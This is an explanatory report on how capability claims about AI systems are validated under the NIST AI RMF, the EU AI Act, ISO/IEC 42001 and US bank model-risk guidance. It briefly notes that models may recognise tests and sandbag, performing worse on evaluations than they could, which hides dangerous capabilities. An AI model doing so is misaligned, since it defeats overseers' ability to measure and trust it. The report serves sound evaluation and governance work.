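# Empirical validation of AI capability claims in risk management frameworks

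## What is a capability claim, and what does it mean to validate one?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model or system can, or cannot, do something at a stated level under stated conditions. Examples are "this model answers chemistry exam questions as well as a graduate student" and "this model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon". Companies buy, release and restrict AI products based on such claims, and governments and standards bodies have begun to tell them to check the claims first. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to evaluate claims about a model's capabilities with methods that have empirical support.

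That line belongs to a risk management framework, a structured set of outcomes or requirements that an organisation uses to find, measure and treat risks. The 2024 guidance supplements NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary document for organisations of any size and sector. The AI RMF defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. A false capability claim can distort estimates of either. A buyer who wrongly believes an assistant seldom errs will underestimate the probability of harm, and a developer who wrongly believes a model knows nothing useful about pathogens will misjudge how bad its misuse could be.

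Frameworks mostly describe results and leave the organisation to design the controls that achieve them. A control is a specific measure with an owner and evidence that it operates. An example is "The head of customer service signs a test report before any AI product goes live, and the compliance team keeps the signed copy." A statement like "we test our AI carefully" is not a control because it specifies no measure, owner or evidence.

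US agencies have used "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI" since a presidential order of 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* gives the order in full. The order didn't change the legal definition of artificial intelligence, so pages such as NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* cover the same technology as the 2023 framework.

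Suppose a vendor offers an insurance company an AI assistant for its customer service desk. The assistant writes answers to customers' questions about policies, and the vendor claims that 95% of its answers are correct. The insurer has to decide whether to buy the assistant.

### Models, systems and benchmarks

The vendor in this example built its product around a model licensed from a large developer. The model is the trained network, while the system the customer deals with consists of the model, its instructions, the policy documents it can look up, its other tools, its safeguards and the people who use it. Two vendors can build on the same model and sell systems that behave quite differently.

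Writers on AI do not keep to this distinction. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) — *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) — 

collects dozens of competing definitions. One, from the company Mind Foundry, describes a model as a mathematical representation that captures patterns in data. Another, from the Center for Humane Technology, starts out about "AI systems" and ends up about "an AI model", as though the words were interchangeable.

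For anyone relying on a test, a bare model and an assistant built on it are not interchangeable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models' test results across formats and ways of deploying them, and found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. The size of the gap could not be predicted from one format alone, so an insurer buying an assistant cannot take the developer's figure for the bare model and subtract a standard amount. This finding concerns safety scores, and the gap for capability scores ran in a different direction. In both cases, the insurer needs results for the assistant it would install.

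Most published figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. Benchmarks are cheap to run and give everyone the same questions, but they quickly become outdated. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people regularly introduce new benchmarks, improve on them, game them and saturate them. A saturated benchmark no longer separates the leading models because they all score near the top. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". It still recommends automated benchmarks to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but warns that they cannot meet every objective.

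### Testing, verification and validation

NIST calls the work of checking an AI system "testing, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV. The four words overlap in ordinary speech, but NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a future international standard distinguishes them.

Evaluation is the broadest term. It means using a documented method to determine whether or how far something meets a set of criteria, and it can include interviews with users as well as measurements. Testing is a method of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. For example, a test might count how many questions in a dataset get the expected answer from an assistant.

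Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it is fit for its intended use. Suppose the vendor's specification calls for a reply within three seconds, a reference to the relevant policy clause, and 95% correct answers on the vendor's own list of 1,000 questions. An engineer can verify all of that without knowing anything about the insurer. Validating the assistant requires knowing which policies the insurer sells, what its customers ask, and what happens to a customer who acts on a wrong answer. The NIST outline requires this knowledge for validation.

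A vendor therefore cannot validate its product for a customer it knows nothing about, however thorough its tests. Validation is also hard for the customer, who knows the use but usually lacks the developer's understanding of the model. In practice they have to exchange information, and often only the contract obliges them to.

"Validate" has another meaning in educational and psychological testing, where validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of a test score. The same arithmetic test may support one conclusion but not another, so no test is valid or invalid in itself. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), turns this into three questions: what is the claim, what was tested, and do the two match? Validating a capability claim means answering those questions with evidence, and the insurer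 needs this as well as validation in the engineers' sense.

The definitions of the four terms are still changing. When NIST published the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August 2026, it again asked the public to comment on how to define them. A buyer who reads "validated" in a sales document should ask what the vendor means by it.

### Four kinds of claim

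Capability claims need different evidence depending on what they assert. Many problems with these claims arise when people use evidence for one kind of claim to support another.

The most modest capability claim is about a score, such as "the assistant answered 950 of our 1,000 test questions correctly." The evidence for it is a record of the test, including the questions, the system version, its settings and the scoring rule, and ideally a second run by someone else. The claim can be true and still be of little use to a buyer, for example if the model scored 95% because it had seen the answers during training.

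A claim about performance at a job, such as "the assistant handles customers' policy questions as well as your staff do," goes further. The evidence for it has to come from the job, or from something very like it, with realistic questions, ordinary users and a comparison with the people who do the work now. That human baseline is difficult to set up because, as the NIST framework notes, AI systems carry out different tasks from humans and perform tasks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and often seems to overstate usefulness. Better models do not close this gap, because the fault is in what the tests can predict. Although models have improved a great deal since December 2025, when the report's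 evidence stops, the Singapore Consensus, published in August 2026, still found it "persistently challenging" to learn about real-world capabilities from laboratory evaluations.

Some claims are about a general ability, such as reasoning or understanding. A Stanford HAI brief distinguishes a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract and can be measured only indirectly. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion, and intelligence is a construct. A high arithmetic score is good evidence that a model will work as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. The brief gives two real examples, OpenAI's claim of "human-level performance" for GPT-4 on graduate exams and Anthropic's claim of "graduate-level reasoning capabilities" for Claude.

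To support a claim of that sort, a developer needs an account of what the ability consists of, reasons to think the chosen tasks require it, and agreement with other tests of the same ability. The first two are often missing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that only 53.4% came with a justification for treating them as a valid measure of an important phenomenon. A claim without this support may still be true, but a reader cannot tell from the score. For example, a model may reason very well even though the benchmark cited in its favour is a bad measure of reasoning.

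A single clear success disproves a claim that a dangerous ability is absent, such as "This model cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon", but a long run of failures doesn't prove it, since the testers may have asked badly or given up early. The International AI Safety Report adds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go undetected. The evidence therefore has to include how hard the testers tried to find the ability as well as what they found. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with ordinary products. If the vendor says that no customer can talk the assistant into promising cover that the policy excludes, the insurer should ask who tried, for how long and by what means.

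### Who makes the claims, and what depends on them

Developers make capability claims when they announce a model and when they publish its safety documents. Sellers who build on the model repeat the developer's figures and add their own. Buyers also make capability claims, though they rarely call them that. A manager who writes in a budget request that an AI assistant will handle 60% of calls has made a claim about job performance, perhaps with no test to support it. The NIST framework warns that people may assume AI systems work, and work well, in all settings. Buyers can rely on that assumption without anyone writing it down as a claim.

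Capability claims inform different decisions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites earlier work showing that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while adopters use them to judge whether it can automate particular tasks. Claims also affect decisions about safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. For these developers, being unable to support the claim that the danger was absent was enough reason to add protections, even though they had not shown that it was real.

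Capability claims could even decide which rules apply. A 2022 proposal by Moës, one of the definitions in the collection on models and systems, would count an AI system as "general purpose" under European law if it scored above a set percentage on an official test suite. Moës thought this was the most accurate option, but harder to put into practice than letting companies report for themselves which tasks their systems could foreseeably do. Self-reporting, however, had "many loopholes".

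Who a mistaken capability claim harms depends on the claim. A vendor that overstates what an assistant can do harms the buyer and its customers first. When a developer understates what a model can do, the people at risk may have no dealings with the developer, and so no contract under which to complain.

### What the insurer cannot tell from "95%"

So far, the vendor's figure is at most an incomplete claim about a score, though it sounds like a claim about performance at a job. The insurer would need to know at least four more things.

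- Which questions? Suppose that 900 of the vendor's 1,000 questions were simple ones about payment dates and addresses, and the assistant got 98% of them right. The other 100 concerned exclusions and disputed claims, and it got 68% of those right. The total is 950 correct answers, or 95%. If half of the insurer's own customers ask about exclusions and disputes, the same assistant will be right about 83% of the time.
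- Which users? The vendor's staff may have typed complete, well-spelled questions. Customers leave out their policy type, ask two things at once, or write in a second language.
- Which version? The vendor may have changed the instructions since the test, or the developer may have replaced the underlying model. NIST's outline treats evaluation results as bound to a time, all the more so for AI because systems and their surroundings change.
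- Who judged the answers correct, and by what rule? The judge could have been an insurance lawyer, a junior employee of the vendor or another AI model. An answer that quotes the right clause but omits the deadline for filing a claim might pass with one of them and fail with another.

The NIST framework already says that accuracy measurements should always be accompanied by details of the method and by clearly defined, realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. It also suggests breaking results down by segment, which would have exposed the 68%, and notes that some failures do more harm than others. For example, a customer who gets a wrong answer about flood cover can lose a house, while one who gets a wrong office address only has to make a phone call.

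With those details, the vendor could instead say, "Using the policy documents in force on 1 March, version 4.2 of the assistant answered 1,000 questions drawn at random from your customers' messages of the past year. Two of your claims handlers, working separately, both judged 950 of the answers correct." The insurer could check every part of that statement, though it would still have to ask whether next year's customers will resemble last year's.

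## What does the NIST framework ask for?

The AI RMF specifies what kinds of results the insurer should be able to show, but not how accurate its assistant must be. According to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed to the text over 18 months, which may be one reason it is so general.

### Functions, subcategories and profiles

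NIST groups the results it asks for under four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies across the other three. Under Map, an organisation works out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks. Under Manage, it decides what to do about them, including whether to deploy the system.

Each function is divided into categories, and each category into subcategories, most of them only a sentence or two long. Digital Policy Alert's *US* (2023) reproduces the full set of 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Measure has 22 subcategories, more than any other function. A typical one, MEASURE 2.1, reads "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used during TEVV are documented." NIST warns in *AI RMF 1.0* that the actions are not a checklist, and it allows organisations to select only some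 of the categories.

NIST gives more detailed advice in companion documents. The Playbook, an online guide, suggests actions for the subcategories. A profile adapts the framework to a sector, a technology or a type of use. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile, lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions to address them. It covers only some of the 72 subcategories, and NIST notes that an action meant for developers may not apply to companies that deploy their models.

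The line about capability claims is one of these actions, the second under MEASURE 2.3 (MS-2.3-002). It is a suggestion in a supplement to a voluntary framework, so an insurer could adopt the AI RMF without reading it. However, the framework's subcategories overlap with it considerably, and an organisation that followed them carefully would test most claims anyway.

### The clauses on measurement

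Before any testing, an organisation following MAP 2.3 identifies and records what its tests need to be scientifically sound, including experimental design, representative data and "construct validation". Construct validation means checking that a measure captures the abstract quality it stands for. The insurer can count how many answers a grader marks as correct, but it cares about whether customers understand their cover. An accurate answer that most customers misread would score well and still do harm. To satisfy MAP 2.3, the insurer would write down why it thinks graders' marks are a fair stand-in for customers' understanding.

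Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation chooses what to measure, starting with its most significant risks, and documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. The record of unmeasured risks helps a buyer, because a test report covers only what someone tested. The insurer's list might include questions in Polish, which nobody tried, and the losses of customers who discover a wrong answer only when they make a claim two years later. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on this function, also suggests recording which metrics the organisation considered and rejected, and finding tests that show whether the system is "functioning as claimed". It also recommends red-teaming, in which testers attack a system, to find mismatches between claimed and actual performance.

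Under MEASURE 3.2, organisations need only consider ways of tracking risks that current techniques can hardly assess. An insurer that considered tracking such a risk and decided against it would have complied. The only action the Profile adds to MEASURE 3.2 is to set up a process for spotting new risks and to consult people outside the organisation.

Under MEASURE 1.3, NIST wants regular assessments to involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". Because of the "and/or", a vendor can comply by involving an engineer from another team. The Playbook also suggests checking whether assessors have enough independence, standing and resources, and whether their incentives favour finding problems.

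MEASURE 2.1, which covers recording test sets, metrics and tools, would give the insurer much of the information missing from the vendor's "95%" claim. NIST gives it one sentence and suggests no actions for it in the Profile. Further guidance is in the Playbook, where NIST points to existing formats such as model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model and its test results.

MEASURE 2.3 and MEASURE 2.5 bear most directly on capability claims. Under MEASURE 2.3, an organisation measures performance and demonstrates it "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". The measurement can be qualitative, so customer interviews could count as well as scores. According to the Playbook, the condition is there because tests on fixed datasets can only predict real effects from an approximation of how people will use the system. NIST studies the gap between laboratory and use in its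 ARIA programme. In the meantime, it suggests testing in "non-optimized conditions" and recording how the test setting differs from the real one. The insurer might note that its testers typed full sentences at a desk, while many customers will write from a phone beside a damaged car.

Under MEASURE 2.5, the organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. Besides construct validity, the Playbook lists internal and external validity. Internal validity means that no other factor explains the result. An improvement in the assistant's score after an upgrade would lack internal validity if the score rose only because the new questions were easier. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. NIST also suggests logging every attempt to use the system beyond the range in which it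 is known to be valid. For example, the insurer would record which customers asked its home insurance assistant about pensions.

All of this feeds into MANAGE 1.1, under which the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead.

### What the Profile adds

NIST lists four actions under MEASURE 2.3. MS-2.3-001 is to consider scores on suites of benchmarks when choosing a model to build on, either by training it further or connecting it to documents it can look up. The vendor would do this when picking the model behind the assistant. Benchmarks only help compare starting points here, and NIST does not suggest that a good score shows the finished product works.

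Action MS-2.3-002 is to "evaluate claims of model capabilities using empirically validated methods." NIST links it to two of the 12 risks, information security and confabulation (confidently presenting false content), but not to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claims that a model lacks abilities related to these weapons fit more naturally under GV-1.2-002, an action to establish policies for evaluating "risk-relevant capabilities" before and after deployment, through internal and external evaluations.

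MS-2.3-003 calls for sharing pre-deployment test results with the people who can approve a release. Without this step, a test team can find a serious fault and record it where no decision-maker will see it. MS-2.3-004 calls for using a purpose-built testing environment, such as NIST's Dioptra software.

The first action under MEASURE 2.5 warns organisations not to extrapolate performance or capabilities from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". A sales demonstration with six well-chosen questions is all three. The vendor's 1,000-question test is systematic and not anecdotal, but it may be narrow, since 900 of the questions concerned payment dates and addresses. To serve its purpose, the warning must cover tests with only some of these faults, despite the "and", because even a systematic test misleads about untested tasks if it is narrow.

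In an appendix to the Profile, NIST gives examples of anecdotal tests of a model's capabilities. They include video games and exams designed for humans, such as intelligence tests and professional licensing exams. NIST says that passing such an exam does not guarantee that the system is valid or reliable in that domain. By this standard, OpenAI's claim about GPT-4 and graduate exams supports conclusions about the model's exam performance but very little about professional work.

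### Two readings of one sentence

MS-2.3-002 can be read in two ways. The weaker reading requires an organisation to test a claim before relying on it, using any sensible empirical test. The stronger reading also requires that the test method itself has been shown to work.

Suppose the vendor uses another AI model to grade the assistant, and this grader accepts every correct answer but also half of the wrong ones. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the grader will mark 95% of its answers correct.

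On the weaker reading, the insurer could run 500 of its own customers' messages through the assistant, score the output with the vendor's grader and compare the result with the claim. It would get about 95% and sign the contract, reaching the wrong conclusion even though it had checked more than many buyers do.

On the stronger reading, the insurer would also need evidence about the grader. It could ask its claims handlers to mark 200 of the same answers without seeing the grader's marks. About 20 would be wrong, and the handlers would find that the grader had passed around ten of them. The insurer would also want some evidence that the whole test predicts live performance, for example from a pilot with a few hundred customers. The same principle applies to claims that something cannot happen. If testers fail to talk the assistant into promising excluded cover, that result is stronger evidence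 if they succeeded against a version with its safeguards switched off.

The stronger reading fits the wording better because "validated" describes the methods, and two lines later NIST uses "empirically evaluate" where it means only that someone should run tests. As NIST uses the word, validation is always for an intended use. A test method's intended use is to find out whether the claim is true, so a method that works for medical questions still needs checking before anyone applies it to insurance. The Profile also has an action under MEASURE 2.13 to demonstrate construct validity for each metric used before deployment, and to estimate the metric's biases and statistical variance. An organisation that did this would meet most of what the stronger reading requires.

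NIST may not have meant that only fully validated methods count. It never defines "empirically validated", and in the same document it concedes that current tests before deployment "may be inadequate" or poorly matched to real use. It also allows organisations to use recommended practices until more rigorous ones mature. If only fully validated methods counted, few organisations could have complied in 2024, so it seems unlikely that NIST meant to suggest such a strict standard.

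The drafting history doesn't settle the matter. The public draft of the Profile contains the same sentence, word for word, among ten actions under MEASURE 2.3 and twelve under MEASURE 2.5. The final version has four and six. NIST removed from the two lists actions such as field testing on part of the population before full deployment, documenting the construct validity of methods "relative to their context of use", and setting minimum performance standards for reliability and validity. Some of these ideas appear elsewhere in the Profile in another form. But a reader looking for help with capability claims in MEASURE 2.3 now finds the general instruction without most of the practical steps that accompanied it in the draft.

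A reasonable approach is to accept the stronger reading of the sentence and require more evidence when the stakes are higher. NIST does something similar in GV-3.2-001, which calls for the robustness of independent evaluations to be proportional to the risks. The insurer can trust a simple check for answers about office addresses, but it should know how often its graders miss a mistake in answers about flood cover.

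### What the text leaves open

NIST sets no threshold, whichever reading the insurer adopts. It states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that people should use judgement in choosing both metrics and threshold values. In the Profile, NIST tells organisations to establish minimum performance thresholds as part of their approval process (GV-1.3-002), but gives no figures. Two insurers could therefore set thresholds of 99% and 80% and both follow the framework.

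The framework also does not list accepted methods. In 2023 NIST described a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness, so it had no agreed set of methods to list. The framework does not specify what evidence an organisation must produce either. Its clauses repeatedly call for documentation, and one action in the Profile is to keep a history of TEVV work, but a two-page memo and a 200-page report could both qualify. NIST does not penalise organisations that ignore these provisions.

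Businesses that use the framework like its flexibility. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) describes a letter from the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations to the US Commerce Department, of which NIST is part. They praised the framework as a "common language" and argued that its voluntary, non-prescriptive approach lets it work across jurisdictions. The associations are not neutral, because their members would bear the cost of stricter rules and have already invested in the present ones, but their argument is a good one. A universal 95% threshold would be needlessly strict for an assistant that recommends films and far too lax for one that checks drug doses. Fixed test methods would also become outdated, since developers saturate benchmarks so quickly, and a small firm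 may be unable to afford tests that a large bank can run every week.

The complaint is that an organisation which chooses its own metric, threshold, testers and evidence can hardly fail. Outsiders therefore learn little from the statement "We follow the NIST AI RMF". If two vendors both make it, an insurer cannot tell whether either has tested its product well. NIST acknowledges part of the problem, warning that people can oversimplify or game measurements and that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives. In 2023 it also deferred the question of whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

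Flexibility seems easier to defend for decisions inside an organisation than for statements to outsiders. An insurer that sets its own threshold too low will bear many of the resulting losses, while a vendor that does the same passes much of the loss on to others. Requiring vendors who cite the framework to disclose which test they ran, who ran it and what result they would have treated as a failure could largely address the complaint about flexibility without a universal threshold.

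### More specific guidance

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have filled in some of the detail with a profile for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The profile, updated in 2025, attaches specific practices to NIST's clauses. For example, under MEASURE 1.1, where NIST refers to "approaches and metrics", it gives guidance on red-teaming and capability benchmarks. It also incorporates actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile.

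The 2025 version of the Berkeley profile gives more attention to how tests of dangerous capabilities can go wrong. It covers sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse on a test than it could, under GOVERN 2.1 and MAP 5.1. It also covers situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested, under MAP 5.1. A developer following only NIST's clauses could document an evaluation in full without ever checking for sandbagging. However, the Berkeley profile is no more binding than NIST's, and it leaves agentic systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for later versions. A separate version of the NIST framework for financial companies specifies individual controls.

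NIST is working on a standard for TEVV. It calls this a "zero draft", a preliminary text that it will give to the committee representing the United States in international AI standardisation. If that committee and its international counterpart take up the proposal, the usual negotiation follows, in which NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor.

The definitions would be the most useful addition for capability claims. NIST plans to define the validity and reliability of a TEVV approach separately from those of the AI system under test, and may also define measurement error. The insurer could then require in its contract that the vendor's test method be valid in the standard's sense, and the two sides would have less room to argue about what "validated" means. The standard would also help organisations derive requirements from their objectives, and its appendices would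 contain worked examples and a survey of current methods. Organisations would still set their own thresholds, and the standard would not prescribe any of the surveyed methods, because NIST considers the field to be moving too fast.

NIST published the outline for the TEVV project in July 2025 and still listed the project at the outline stage in August 2026. The first zero draft, released in July 2026, covered documentation for AI models and datasets, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). Meanwhile, NIST has issued the draft TEVV-Athlon framework and guidance on running benchmarks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the TEVV-Athlon as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". This continues the AI RMF's approach,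 with more help for organisations that don't know where to start.

### The revision of the AI RMF

NIST is revising the AI RMF. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* web page. In August 2026 NIST still described the new version as in progress. Saxton's crosswalk in *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), a table matching one framework's requirements to another's, still used the old version and its 72 items when he checked it on 10 November. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a replacement.

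The Action Plan's instructions most obviously affect GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity, and MAP 1.2, on the make-up of teams. The measurement clauses discussed above do not mention any of the subjects that NIST has to remove, though NIST could still change those clauses for other reasons. Once it has revised the framework, NIST plans to update the Playbook, which contains most of the practical advice on validity.

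## What do laws, bank supervisors and certifiable standards ask for?

NIST cannot penalise a company for ignoring its framework, but other bodies can hold companies to their capability claims. A European Union law will require the makers of some AI systems to test them and declare how accurate they are. Certification bodies inspect how companies manage their AI work. US bank supervisors expect banks to check the models they use, and consumer protection authorities can act against a seller who has no evidence for a claim. Coverage is patchy, and the insurer's customer service assistant, for example, falls outside both the European testing duties and the bank guidance.

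### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest testing duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. AI can also count as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device or lift, that is covered by the existing laws listed in Annex I. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

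An assistant that answers questions about policies is not on the list, and the harm that a wrong answer about flood cover can do is not enough to make it high-risk. If the same vendor also sold a tool that estimates how likely an applicant is to die within 20 years, that tool would be high-risk if the insurer wanted to use it to price life insurance. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) notes that a system's category depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a list, and not on the measured probability and severity of harm.

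For the pricing tool, the vendor would be the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market, and the insurer would be the "deployer", which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, requires a provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The words "prior defined" matter most, because a vendor that chose these after testing could report whichever metric made the product look best or set the pass mark just below the result.

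The vendor might write down in advance that it will test the tool on the records of 50,000 past policyholders, and that the tool passes if 9% to 11% of those given a 10% chance of dying within 20 years died in that time. If 14% died, the tool fails the vendor's own standard, and the insurer would have charged those customers too little.

The provider chooses the thresholds, which must be "appropriate"; the Act does not specify the 9% or the 11%. The risk that remains after the provider's safeguards must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not say who judges. This leaves nearly as much discretion as the NIST framework does, except that the provider must commit to its thresholds before the test and can be fined if it does not.

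The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics to buyers in the instructions for use. *Article 13* also requires the instructions to state the accuracy "which can be expected" and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A test score alone would not satisfy this, because the provider has to state what accuracy the deployer should expect in use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups. If the 50,000 records included only 40 smokers over the age of 70, the insurer should be able to find that out before it prices a policy for one.

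The provider must also keep a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* includes in it the test data and its main characteristics, the metrics, the test logs, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system. Of the high-risk rules, this requirement comes closest to the stronger reading of NIST's line on capability claims, because the provider must defend its method as well as report a result. However, the file is for the authorities. The insurer would receive the instructions for use and would have to negotiate for the rest.

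Providers check their own compliance in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including insurance pricing, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider that has fully applied the relevant European standards can choose to do the same. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess compliance. Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law, which sometimes involves a notified body. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, and the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas if self-checking works badly.

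Chapter XII of the Act sets the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving misleading information to authorities or notified bodies is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies in each case. A small vendor with a turnover of €20 million would therefore face a fine of at most €600,000 for selling a pricing tool it had not tested properly.

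### Late standards and later dates

None of these testing duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The EU's main reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

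The amended law also exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, as long as their design does not change significantly. A single unit sold before then exempts later units of the same type and model. If the vendor first sells its pricing tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that design in 2029 without declaring its accuracy under the Act. The exemption helps vendors less if they update their products often, and it would be hard to argue that a tool rebuilt around a new underlying model still has the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

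The missing documents are harmonised standards, European standards that turn the Act's general duties into technical detail. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies with the duties the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies only once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

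Progress on the standards has been slow. According to a presentation from the Council of the EU, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, and later moved the deadline to August 2026. In October 2025 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation on its draft went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from the consultation would wait for the next version, so companies may have to work with a first version that has known faults.

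EN 18286, the first standard written to support the Act, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems, so it covers how a provider organises its work. The standards on risk management and trustworthiness are closer to the testing duties, but they were still under development after EN 18286 came out, according to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public website on quality and standards. A vendor preparing to test its pricing tool can read what the law requires but does not yet have an official account of how to carry out the tests.

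### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A vendor asked about accuracy may instead offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, published in December 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. An annex lists 38 controls. Certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with yearly audits to check that the management system still works. Dhiman stresses that the standard governs the organisation's processes, not the release of any particular product.

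An auditor usually works in two stages. In the first, the auditor mostly reads documents: the scope of the management system, the AI policy, the risk assessment, and the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out others. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company does what its documents describe.

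Under one of the controls, the organisation defines and documents how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and by what criteria. Suppose the vendor's written procedure requires a 1,000-question test with a pass mark of 80%, and its records contain a signed report of 82% for the last release. The vendor has followed its procedure. The auditor does not need to ask the assistant any questions, and does not decide whether 80% is good enough for an insurance company.

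If the auditor finds a serious gap, the certification body can withhold, suspend or withdraw the certificate until the company fixes it. There is no fine, but a company whose customers insist on certification might lose more from a suspension than from a modest fine.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to certification bodies. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, including what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. This makes it less likely that an auditor who doesn't understand machine learning will approve a poor testing process. A better auditor may ask harder questions about why the vendor chose 80%, but the certificate still covers the management system, and the audit does not test the product.

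Srivastava (2026) observes in *R-BED* that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the AI RMF sets out how to get from a test result to a decision to authorise a system. He proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and tying it to a particular version of the system, which would help answer the insurer's question about which version the vendor tested. He has not yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

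A certificate still has some value to a buyer, because a vendor that keeps signed test reports and version records can answer questions about its 95% figure much faster than one that doesn't. The insurer should ask for the scope and statement of applicability, since a certificate may cover only one of the vendor's offices or products, and then for the test report. It should not treat the certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act. Dhiman does not regard legal conformity and voluntary certification as interchangeable, and the EU has its own quality management standard, EN 18286.

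### Model validation in US banks

Bank supervisors have the longest experience with this problem. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on quantitative models, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The agencies told banks to have models validated by people who did not build or use them and had no stake in whether the models passed.

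SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", which required validators to be independent, to understand the model well enough to find its weaknesses, and to have enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. A junior analyst from another department would be independent but might lack both the knowledge and the standing. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically.

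Under the guidance, banks were to validate a model by checking its assumptions, monitoring it as conditions changed, and comparing its predictions with what happened. For a mortgage model, the validator might ask whether it made sense to assume that house prices in different regions would not all fall together. If the model had predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 4% did, someone had to explain the difference. The guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, and it also applied to models bought from vendors.

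Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says that banks spent heavily on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures as a result. It adds that SR 11-7 had become more prescriptive in practice than its writers intended, especially for small community banks, judging by industry feedback and the OCC's comments.

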